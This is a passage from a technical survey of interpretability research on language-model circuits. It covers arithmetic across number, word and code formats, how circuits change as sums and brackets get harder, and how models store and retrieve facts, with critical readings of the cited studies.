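The last column follows from the overlaps. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share about 1% of their members, so even the Italian circuit overlaps with the digit circuit far more than chance would predict. De Varda and colleagues don't report how much the circuits from two samples of digit problems overlap, so we can't tell how far these figures are below that baseline.

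Models with more overlap between their English and digit circuits were better at the English problems (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result was not statistically significant.

The same pattern appeared for individual problems. De Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the digit circuit's neurons on each worded problem. In models with enough right answers for a comparison, the total was higher on average for the problems they solved. Models almost never gave the right answer when the digit circuit contributed little, and often but not always did when it contributed a lot.

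In a direct patching test of this result, the model read the version with the swapped sign, while the digit circuit's neurons received their values from the original problem. The more this restored the original preference, the more likely the model was to solve the problem without patching. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons.

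### Does low overlap mean a second mechanism?

The low overlap between the circuits for digits and for words doesn't show that models have a second way of reaching right answers, because the circuits for words come mostly from problems that the models got wrong. In Italian, the typical model failed on more than nine problems in ten. A search on those problems finds the neurons behind the wrong answers, and those neurons may have little to do with arithmetic.

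De Varda and colleagues tested part of this problem in Llama-3.1-8B by choosing new samples in which the model solved exactly 80% of the problems in every format. A circuit found on correctly solved digit problems predicted success on worded problems, with correlations of 0.30–0.38, while one found on incorrectly solved digit problems barely did (−0.05 to 0.11). The second circuit came from only 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the first, so it was probably noisier. Whether the model succeeds can evidently affect which circuit a search finds, even when the format stays the same.

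On the balanced samples, a circuit found in any format also predicted success in every other format. We would expect this if the model uses some of the same neurons whenever it succeeds, in all four formats. But de Varda and colleagues don't report how much the balanced circuits overlap, which would show more directly how much of the original difference came from the model's failures.

The format of the answers may also lower the overlap. Each prompt includes one solved example in the same format, so the model presumably answers a worded problem in words. The neurons that promote "66" could then differ from those that promote "sixty" even if the model computes the sum in the same way.

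Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, avoid both problems. They compared equations, Python code and word problems in three Llama models, identified the neurons using only problems that the model solved, and made every answer a single number token. They found a compact set of neurons common to all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap was highest among the 50–100 most important neurons in each layer and fell as they added less important ones, which therefore depend more on the format.

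They also took problems that the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the model's errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model fails because of the state of a shared circuit, not because it uses a different one.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Naganna and colleagues copied values at the last position from layer 16 onwards, which is also where the answer becomes readable. The copied values may have just carried the finished answer into the failed run. If so, the result shows that the formats can use the same neurons to produce an answer, but it doesn't show that the failed run was using them for the right computation.

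The components that process the prompt seem to transfer less well between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier research that found a small set of attention connections that carry the numbers to the last position in direct arithmetic, but these connections were not enough for word problems or code. A circuit found on all these formats together would then keep many of the same neurons for producing the answer and mostly add components that identify the numbers and their roles.

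## What happens to a circuit when instances of the task get harder?

Using longer numbers changes a sum itself, unlike writing it in words or as Python code. The parts of a model that add 3 and 4 may not be enough to add 48,213 and 6,907. Similarly, the parts that handle short chains of reasoning or code with shallow nesting may not be enough for longer chains or deeper nesting.

### Four kinds of difficulty

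An instance can be harder because the input is longer, the answer takes more steps, or the prompt contains more possible answers, as when an IOI prompt names three people instead of two. Researchers also call an instance hard when the model tends to get it wrong, which depends on the model as well as the prompt. These kinds of difficulty often increase together. For example, eight-digit sums have longer prompts and answers than two-digit sums, involve more carrying, and lead to more errors.

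Different ways of making a task harder can have different effects. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied tasks that a simple machine could solve by moving between a fixed set of states. For each task, a language model was most likely to answer correctly at a particular length of written reasoning. That length rose with the number of steps the machine needed, but not with the number of states. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar difference on logic puzzles. Lengthening the puzzles from 20 to 250 statements reduced efficiency, which combines accuracy with the number of tokens used, the most. Adding people and attributes reduced it a lot at first, then had less and less effect. These results concern written reasoning, not circuits, but they suggest that "harder" is too vague to explain why a circuit changed.

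A model that still solves the harder instances could do so in three ways.

| Response | Does the easy circuit work on hard prompts? | Does the hard circuit work on easy prompts? | Edges needed for the same faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the same circuit | Yes | Yes | About the same |
| Recruit more parts | No | Usually | More |
| Switch to another mechanism | No | No | More or fewer |

The model can also fail. There is then no successful computation to find, and a search returns the parts behind the wrong answer.

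### Sixty-four kinds of addition

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Subtask (6, 7), for example, consists of adding a six-digit number and a seven-digit number. The model was Gemma-2-2B, and each prompt included three solved examples.

Sun didn't choose which edges belong to the circuit. Instead, every one of the model's roughly 79,000 edges received a score:

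c(e) = average of [L(model with edge e ablated) − L(full model)]

L measures the change in the model's predictions. Sun used the KL divergence from the intact model, summed over all the answer tokens, and estimated the scores with EAP-IG. The replacement values came from another problem in the same subtask. The complete set of scores is a soft circuit, which has no cut-off and so avoids an arbitrary choice of how many edges to keep.

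To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranked the edges in each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n edges and d is the difference between an edge's two ranks, then (without ties)

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If the top two of five edges swap places, Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9, so ρ doesn't distinguish a change among the most important edges from a change among edges that hardly matter.

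Circuit stability is the average of this correlation over pairs of subtasks, weighted toward more common subtasks. Sun expects a model with one general method for addition to have similar edge rankings regardless of the number of digits. If a model instead uses a separate method for each length, there will be some lengths it has no method for.

Sun also grouped subtasks into families whose soft circuits correlate above a chosen threshold. At 0.4, all 64 subtasks form one family. Between 0.5 and 0.53, sums with the longer number first separate from sums with the longer number second. At 0.6, there are about five families: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a second number with only one digit. As the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family.

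### How many addition circuits is that?

Gemma-2-2B has from one to 64 addition circuits, depending on the threshold. A count would be more convincing if it stayed the same over a wide range of thresholds, but 80% of the families appear between thresholds of 0.58 and 0.79, or about one new family for every 0.004 increase. The count of five comes from the start of this range.

Sun gives two pieces of evidence for the five families. Several families stay together as the threshold rises, and they also form separate groups on a two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which doesn't use a threshold. The map is weak evidence because it was made with t-SNE, which tends to show small clumps even in data without real groups when set to focus on a few nearest neighbours, as it was here.

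It would help more to have a baseline for how well rankings correlate between two samples of problems from the same subtask. Those rankings would also differ somewhat, and Sun doesn't report their correlation. If it were only 0.7, splits above that threshold would not be evidence about addition.

The single family at 0.4 is also hard to interpret. Sun takes it as a sign that no two subtasks rely on entirely separate components, but a family can include subtasks that have little in common. If A correlates with B at 0.6 and B with C at 0.6, all three could be in one family even if A and C are uncorrelated. Two subtasks could also correlate partly because the same edges never matter for either.

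When Sun converted soft circuits into ordinary ones, he kept the top 200 components in each, whatever the number of digits, so we can't tell from these results how large an addition circuit needs to be. The circuits for (7, 7) and (8, 8) shared many of their components, but the circuit for (2, 7) looked different.

### Does the model know that a + b = b + a?

Sun argues that a model that understands commutativity could swap the numbers before adding them, so it should treat (2, 7) and (7, 2) alike. But the two subtasks are in different families. Sun also tested 1,000 problems per subtask, and accuracy was generally higher with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

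The accuracy gap is good evidence that the model doesn't use commutativity reliably, since a model that did would solve both versions equally often. The difference between the circuits is weaker evidence, because the digits to be added are in different places in the swapped problem. The model may need different heads to find them but could then use the same neurons to add them. Swapping internal states between the two versions would show whether the computations converge at some layer, but Sun didn't try this. Length can't explain the difference, though, because the prompt and answer lengths are about the same in both orders.

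Sun's second argument is that the model doesn't systematically reuse its parts, as it would if it broke long sums into short ones. Such a model could solve (6, 7) with the circuit for (6, 6) plus a one-digit addition, so neighbouring subtasks should have similar soft circuits and accuracy should decline gradually. But (6, 6) and (6, 7) are in different families, as are (8, 1) and (8, 2), and accuracy drops steeply from (6, 6) to (6, 7).

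This doesn't follow from the correlations. A model that added column by column would also need parts to line up the digits and handle carrying, so its circuits for problems of two lengths could differ considerably and still contain the same one-digit adder. The rank correlation falls whether the model uses additional parts or switches to another mechanism, and Sun didn't run the transfer tests that could distinguish these cases.

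*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives some support to the first possibility. When the researchers gave the neurons for one digit of an answer their values from another sum, mainly that digit changed. For instance, if the original answer was 347 and the other sum's answer was 592, changing the units neurons would make 342 more likely. Longer sums could therefore use additional digit circuits while keeping the ones for shorter sums, although this study used different models and tested answers of only three digits.

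Within a family, Sun thinks the model does reuse its parts, because accuracy declines smoothly as the numbers get longer. The model solves about 95% of one-digit sums, so if a longer sum required n of them, about 0.95ⁿ of the answers should be right. Sun fitted the formula

accuracy = b − c × 0.95^(ax)

where x is the total number of digits and a, b and c are adjustable. It fits almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) for sums of equal-length numbers and for sums with a one-digit second number. But each of these groups has only eight subtasks, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any smooth decline through eight points. If a is negative, it even describes a decline that speeds up, which is not what compounding errors would produce.

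Accuracy could also affect the soft circuits directly. Sun's scores measure how edges affect the model's predictions, right or wrong, and Sun doesn't mention removing problems the model got wrong. De Varda and colleagues found that circuits from solved and unsolved sums behave differently even when the format is the same. Gemma's soft circuits may therefore change between subtasks partly because the model fails more often on some of them, so the instability could be a result of poor performance rather than its cause.

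### Phase transitions

The families build on an earlier study of the same 64 subtasks in the same model. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) call a model algorithmically unstable if its circuits for two subtasks differ by more than a chosen amount, and they call a change of that size a phase transition. The change need not be abrupt, despite the name.

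Sun and colleagues divided the subtasks into three groups after looking at accuracy: numbers of equal length, sums with a one-digit number, and everything else. They then used activation patching to measure the effect of each attention head. Heads in layers 14–17 mattered most for numbers of equal length. Sums with a one-digit number relied on both early and late heads. The remaining sums used heads spread throughout the model, including many from the other two groups. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model combines the circuits for simpler sums, which would mean that the circuit grows for harder sums rather than being replaced by a different one.

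When one number had a single digit, more heads seemed to be involved if the longer number came second. This could mean that different subtasks use different heads, not that any subtask needs more. The summary for each group shows how often each head was among the top 5% for a subtask, so every subtask contributes the same number of heads.

The study's biggest weakness is that it compared only attention heads, assuming that MLP blocks mainly retrieve facts. Nikankin and colleagues found that MLP blocks produce the answers to arithmetic problems, so the comparison left out the parts of the model most likely to do the adding. It can show that the model moves digits around differently for different lengths, but not that it adds them differently.

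### Brackets and written reasoning

Sun also tested logical expressions such as "not (True)" in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The expressions had up to nine words and up to six levels of brackets. If "not" is the only operator, brackets never change the value, so a good model should treat expressions with and without them alike. But the soft circuits for the two kinds of expression differed significantly. Adding brackets also reduced accuracy by 40% and often changed the model's answer.

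With "and" included, brackets can change the value: "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The soft circuits differed here too, but accuracy changed little when Sun added brackets. The same happened with "or". Sun concludes that instability is harmful only when the two kinds of expression call for the same method. That is reasonable, but it means a difference between soft circuits can't predict failure unless we already know how the task should work. Many of the brackets added to these expressions also leave the value unchanged. In Sun's example, "(not False) and True" and "not False and True" are both true. Separating the expressions whose value changes from the rest would test the idea better.

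The last experiment tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, such as one about a footballer who scored a touchdown. Sun split the data at random into five parts and compared the soft circuits from each part. The correlations between these circuits were significantly higher with chain-of-thought prompting, and so was accuracy.

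Random parts don't differ in difficulty, so this shows only that the rankings vary less from sample to sample, as Sun largely acknowledges. Written reasoning also has many more tokens than a short answer, and combining the effects on all those tokens could make the rankings steadier even if the model's computation doesn't change.

Experiments with small models give clearer evidence that written reasoning lets a model reuse its parts. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) trained transformers to link facts by writing out each intermediate result. A model with two layers learned a two-stage circuit for linking two facts. When the training data included three-fact examples, accuracy on new combinations rose above 0.9 and the circuit had three stages. Each written result became part of the next input, so the model could reuse the same weights at each stage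 and handle harder problems with more passes instead of more parts.

### Longer chains without written reasoning

A model that must answer immediately has a fixed number of layers in which to compute the answer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use more of these layers when they must combine more family relationships. The prompts were short stories that required combining between 2 and 10 relationships, or hops. In one story, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so the model should complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter".

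They first applied the model's final output matrix after each layer to see when the right answer became readable. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories. They also changed one relationship in a story and restored the model's original internal state at different layers and positions. In longer stories, information about the relationship generally began moving to later words at an earlier layer. It also reached the final position at an earlier layer, but not in stories with more varied relationships.

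The pattern was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models that Curth and colleagues trained on the task. When they updated all the weights, the models solved longer stories at later layers. These models then did worse on stories of 11–15 hops, longer than any in training. Models trained with small updates to only the attention weights kept their accuracy on those stories, even though the answer became readable at about the same depth for every length. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses all its layers for 10 hops has none left for 15. But updating all the weights also destroyed the models' general language ability, which may have contributed to the difference in accuracy.

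Other studies found no such adaptation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that depth of processing doesn't change with the complexity of the input. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports about the same effective depth on everyday language, school mathematics and competition problems. But those are three different tasks, and each measurement averaged over many answer tokens. The family stories isolate the number of hops better, though their effect in ordinary pretrained models is small.

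An extra hop may not add a separate stage. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common view that a model resolves hops one after another in successive layers. It cites earlier evidence that models can still answer some multi-hop questions after researchers remove the first fact in the chain.

Depth also differs from size, because a circuit can span more layers without having more edges. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) comes closer to measuring size. It describes a method that edits a circuit to change facts stored in GPT-2 Large, and tests circuits of 100 to 4,000 edges. With 100–300 edges, accuracy was about 62% on single-hop questions and about 25% on four-hop questions. Performance levelled off above 2,000 edges.

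The paper concludes that multi-hop questions need more connections, but these figures measure how well an edit worked, not how faithful the circuit was. If four independent steps each succeeded 62% of the time, all four would succeed together only about 15% of the time, so low four-hop accuracy doesn't by itself show that those questions use extra connections. The improvement with larger circuits is better evidence that they do.

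Rai and colleagues varied the length of lists and the number of people in IOI, but gave all circuits in a model the same number of edges. This can hide growth, because an easy variant's circuit gets edges it doesn't need but a harder variant might. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), circuits for one group of spelling tasks also did reasonably well on arithmetic when they were given a fixed share of Qwen3-8B's edges. The smallest circuits that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 did worse on arithmetic, probably because they lacked the extra edges. Finding the smallest circuit that reaches a set faithfulness could also measure circuit size for each number of hops or digits, but these studies didn't use the method that way.

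### Deeper brackets

A model can fail on more deeply nested brackets even when its circuit has no missing parts. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on closing between one and four brackets in a line of Python, such as "print(str(str(562". All the models closed one or two brackets perfectly. Most did badly on three or four, and the four GPT-2 models never closed four brackets correctly.

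Each attention head and MLP neuron was tested by which of the four possible answers its output favoured most. In most models, fewer components were reliable at greater depths. Few were reliable at more than one depth. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 heads reached 70% accuracy at exactly one depth, six at two depths, and one at all four. That last head was almost 100% accurate, compared with an average of 96% for the full model.

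A neuron can serve at most two nesting depths well, because its output vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, and a negative activation swaps the two groups. One CodeLlama neuron promotes a single closing bracket when its activation is negative, but both three and four closing brackets when it is positive, so in the positive case it also supports a wrong answer.

The researchers argue that the models fail because unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. To test this, they strengthened the outputs of the most reliable components. Accuracy rose from 0% to around 100% in some models, so the information needed for the answer was evidently available. They studied only components that affect the output directly, so the results don't show how the size of the whole circuit changes with depth.

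The nested-list circuit in Gao and colleagues' sparse model fails on long lists because it averages its signal for nesting depth over the text. The model uses the same circuit on short and long lists, so reusing a circuit doesn't guarantee success on harder instances.

### The hard cases that drop out

Many studies search for circuits using only prompts the model answers correctly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, for example, keeps only the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets right. This filtering makes sense if the goal is to explain how the model succeeds, but it removes hard instances more often than easy ones.

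Suppose a model solves 95% of short sums and 20% of long ones, and a dataset has 500 of each. Keeping only the sums the model solves leaves 475 short and 100 long, so the share of long sums falls from 50% to 17%. Those 100 are also likely to be the easiest long sums, perhaps with little carrying. An edge that matters only for difficult carrying would affect few of the remaining prompts and could easily rank too low to be kept. The circuit will then seem to need fewer parts for long sums than it does.

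Circuits also tend not to reproduce the model's errors on hard prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested four IOI circuits on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and on the 0.9% that it gets wrong. When the ablated parts were replaced with average values, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97–99% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11–42% of those it got wrong. Since there are only two names to choose from, the circuits gave the right answer on most of the prompts that the model got wrong.

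On the prompts it gets wrong, the model uses the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit plus others that lead it to the wrong name. Adding 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit raised agreement on new errors from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, which affects the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. Replacing the object's contribution with that of "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected that objects such as "kiss" involve parts outside the published circuit, and this result shows that the object can affect which name the model predicts.

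Including the model's errors in the search for a circuit doesn't solve the problem. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges still matched 80% of the model's right answers and only 54% of its wrong ones. This is partly because wrong answers often win by a small margin, so small changes can reverse them. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers with the same margin, the gap shrank in several of the science tests but remained large for IOI.

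*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) looked only at sentences on which a model wrongly chooses a gender-stereotyped answer. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and larger circuits gave the stereotyped one more often. A small circuit with high accuracy on hard prompts may therefore be a poor description of how the model handles them.

To separate the effects of difficulty from those of failure, researchers could compare problems the model solves at several levels of difficulty and score its errors separately. Another way to keep accuracy constant is to use samples like De Varda and colleagues', in which the model solved 80% of the problems in every format. For sums of different lengths, researchers could then find the smallest circuit that reaches the same faithfulness at each length, and test each circuit on the other lengths.

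## Is there a compact circuit for recalling facts?

A model that can add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. But no procedure leads from the words "The Colosseum" to "Italy", so the model has to store that fact in its weights, along with a great many others.

We can therefore divide factual recall into a route and a table. The route finds the subject of the prompt (the Colosseum), reads the relation (which country it is in) and brings the answer to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The table stores which answer belongs to which subject. One route could serve many facts, so it might be compact, but the table needs an entry for every fact.

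### Three stages from subject to answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known description of how a language model recalls a fact. In that description, recall on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of" has three stages.

1. Early MLP blocks add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. The vector at "Colosseum" then contains several facts, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
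2. Information about the relation moves to the last token, "of".
3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to look for the matching fact in the subject's vector, and copy "Italy" to the output.

The model can attend only to current and earlier tokens, so on this prompt it gathers facts about the Colosseum before it reaches the word "country", and this first stage can't depend on the question. A prompt that names the relation first, such as "The country that contains the Colosseum is", removes this restriction, so changing the word order could change the first stage too.

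The parts of the model that retrieve facts are not fully separate from the parts that store them. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads in the third stage, which retrieve the answer, often store subject–answer pairs in their own weights.

### How much information the table holds

A simple count shows why the table can't stay small. Suppose a model stores F facts, each with one of A possible answers, and nothing about a subject hints at its answer. There are A^F possible tables, and a model that can hold any one of them needs

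log₂(A^F) = F × log₂ A bits

Storing a table of 10,000 facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, takes 10,000 × 9.97, or about 100,000 bits. Doubling the number of facts doubles the total. An exact description of the table needs just as many bits, so better interpretability methods can't shorten it.

Storing 10,000 facts may still take only a small part of a model. If each weight held two bits, the facts would need 50,000 weights, about 1% of one MLP block in GPT-2 small. But the table grows in proportion to the number of facts. A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks may not show this growth, because a block counts as one component however many facts it stores.

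Real facts are often partly predictable. An athlete's name, for instance, may hint at a nationality. If such hints narrowed 1,000 possible answers to 10, the same 10,000 facts would need about 33,000 bits. The table would still grow with every new fact, though more slowly, and it would not grow when a question is reworded.

### How weights can store facts

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a simple model can come close to this limit. Their most basic store is a single matrix. Every subject and every answer has a random vector of length 1, and the matrix is

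W = Σ (answer vector) × (subject vector)ᵀ

with one term for each fact. To look up a fact, the model multiplies W by the subject's vector. The right term returns its answer at full strength, because the dot product of the subject's vector with itself is 1. The other terms add noise, because random vectors are not quite perpendicular.

A rough calculation shows how many facts fit. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d. Each unwanted term changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/d, and N such terms with random signs add up to about √N/d. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000 facts, the noise is about 0.1 and the right answer scores 1, so the lookup works. With a million facts, the noise is about 1 and the model makes many errors. So the number of facts that fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, d². Nichani and colleagues prove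 this up to logarithmic factors when every subject has a different answer.

They also studied a one-layer transformer that has to pick the subject and the relation out of irrelevant tokens before it looks up the answer. It can answer every question if the number of either its attention weights or its MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The facts can therefore be stored in either set of weights, and real models may differ in which they use. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (2025) reports that early MLP blocks are important for storing facts in GPT-type models, while attention plays the larger role in Qwen-type models.

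*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which training can also change the subjects' vectors. With N subjects and R relations, each subject's vector needs only 6R log N + 1 numbers. It contains the subject's R answers side by side, and a small MLP selects the answer for the queried relation. The MLP's width also grows only logarithmically with N.

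This doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to store the facts, because every subject has its own vector. The facts are now stored in the vectors instead of the MLP, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total number of parameters is similar. But the route for retrieving facts is now separate from the facts themselves. When they froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects suitable vectors for a new set of facts, the MLP selected the right answers without further training.

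This is the clearest separation of route and table so far, but it comes from a small model in which every subject is one token. Most names have several tokens, so the earlier layers of a real model have to combine them into one vector for the subject, and to do that they need to hold at least part of the table.

Questions that link several facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", require more storage if the model answers without writing out the intermediate steps. One of Ravfogel and colleagues' constructions uses one layer for each link, with a full lookup table in every layer. Another stores the answers to all possible chains in the subject's vector. With 10 relations and chains of three links, that is 1,000 answers per subject instead of 10. A model that writes out each intermediate answer reuses one layer for every link, so it needs neither the repeated tables nor the extra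 stored answers.

### An attempt to read the table

In the *Fact Finding* posts of 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out how a real model looks up facts. They chose the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays, and simplified the model's circuit for it. In the simplified circuit, five MLP layers turn the combined token vectors of a name into a vector from which a linear classifier can identify the sport. This circuit was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

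They found a small part of the network that does the lookup, but by their own account they mostly failed to explain how it works. They suggest this is because ideal fact lookup is pure memorisation, and a memorised table has no general rule or meaningful intermediate result for researchers to find. A circuit for facts can therefore be easy to locate and still have no short explanation.

### Adding up partly right answers

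Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that recall is less selective than the three-stage description suggests. That description implies that the last stage picks out one fact and ignores the rest. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts covering ten relations, and applied the model's final output matrix to each component's output to see which answers the component promotes. Because an attention head's output is a sum over tokens, they could also separate the subject's contribution from the relation's.

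They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

- Subject heads take at least ten times as much from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject, whatever the prompt asks. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads do the opposite. They promote many answers of the right kind, such as a range of countries, for any subject.
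- Mixed heads take a substantial amount from both.
- MLP blocks promote many answers of the right kind, much as relation heads do.

Each kind also promotes wrong answers, but only the right answer gets support from every kind. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model's top choice is "France". "Belgium", which fits only the relation, comes second, and "Paris", which fits only the subject, comes third.

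Mixed head 22.15 shows this addition within a single component. The table gives the head's contributions to four logits on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Next word | From "Michael Jordan" | From "plays the sport of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |
| football | 0.354 | below 0.95 | below 1.27 |

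The relation's part alone would favour "games". The subject's part favours "basketball" over "football" by only 0.04, but adding it puts "basketball" first in the total. The relation's part depends on the subject, because earlier layers have already moved some information about Michael Jordan to the words "plays the sport of". For Mike Trout, a baseball player, the same words promote "baseball".

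Across all the prompts, subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. These shares exclude several components that lower that logit. If a circuit search uses a corrupted prompt that replaces the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower, most of the contribution from relation heads and MLP blocks cancels, because it depends little on the subject. The search could then return a small circuit that chooses between Italy and France but omits parts that supply about half of the answer's logit. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI circuit.

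### How much the heads differ between relations

For "plays the sport of", the ten most important heads are two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. For "is in the country of", they are four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much each group matters by removing its direct contribution to the logits. They left its effects on later components in place, because those components can otherwise compensate for the loss.

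The table shows how much the model's loss rose, calculated from the reported percentages. An increase of 2.3 means the model is about a tenth as likely to give the right answer.

| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| is in the country of | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
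| is from the country of | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| has the capital city of | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| plays in the league called the | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| is a product by the company of | 0.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The balance varies widely between relations. Relation heads barely matter for recalling a food's main nutrient, but they matter more than anything else for recalling which company makes a product. The balance differs even between the two relations whose answers are countries. Each relation has only 6 to 15 subjects, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

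Chughtai and colleagues sorted the heads separately for each relation, so these figures don't show how many heads two relations share. They say that many relation heads serve more than one relation, such as head 13.31, which matters for both sports and countries. On "England has the capital city of", the main relation head promotes "city" and "cities" more strongly than "London", much like Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads. Similar factual tasks also share many lexical task heads, so a new relation probably doesn't need an entirely new set.

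The route also changes with model size. In Pythia-6.9B, one head reads only from the relation's words but still promotes the right sport for each player. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the player's name, the head promoted the same list of sports for every player. The larger model evidently moves facts about the subject to the relation's words before this head reads from those words.

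Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared 16 relations in three Llama models and one Qwen model. They recorded every head's output just before the model named the answer, then trained a linear classifier to identify the relation, using five examples of each. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines two kinds of error into one score, with a maximum of 100. The number of possible answers comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

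| Relation | Different answers in Wikidata | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation a star belongs to | 88 | 99 |
| Singer's voice type | 96 | 91 |
| What a bridge crosses | 15,572 | 90 |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76 |
| What something follows | 1,706,612 | 70 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 41 |
| What something is part of | 576,931 | 40 |

Relations with few possible answers were generally easier to identify and tended to depend on fewer heads, measured by how many supplied 95% of the classifier's evidence. This could mean that specific relations have compact routes and broad ones don't, although the number of heads describes the trained classifier, not the model's own computation, and Popovič and Färber point out that their results are only correlations. Texts about the easier relations also had more similar wording. "Mother", "child" and "spouse" all scored below 50, perhaps because they link the same kinds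 of people and are easily confused.

### The relation comes before the subject

Models may use different heads for different relations but keep the steps in the same order. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested this order on eight families of prompts in four models. Only some of the families, such as capitals, languages and chemical symbols, involve facts about the world. The others include past tenses, plurals and opposites.

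Agarwal took the internal state at the last token of one prompt and inserted it at the last token of another. Suppose the state comes from a prompt about the language of Japan and is inserted into a prompt asking for the capital of France. If the model answers "French", the inserted state has changed the relation but not the country, and if it answers "Japanese", the state has changed both.

The most common change was to answers like "French" in the middle layers and to answers like "Japanese" in late layers. Agarwal also swapped the relation and the subject separately, and recorded the first layer at which each swap worked more than 40% of the time in two tested layers in a row.

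| Model | Layers in model | Relation takes effect | Subject takes effect | Gap | Gap with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold from 20% to 50%. The size of the gap is much less certain, because raising the threshold slightly can cut it by more than half.

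The model holds information about the subject well before that information reaches the last token. When Agarwal swapped the state at the subject's token in early layers, the answer changed 90–100% of the time, while swaps at the last token almost never changed it. In late layers, the pattern reversed. These results agree with the stages Geva and colleagues described and extend them to tasks such as forming plurals.

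A shared order of steps is weaker evidence than a shared circuit, because two relations could follow the same steps with different heads. Agarwal doesn't claim to have found the parts that carry the subject's information to the last token.

### Asking for the same fact in other words

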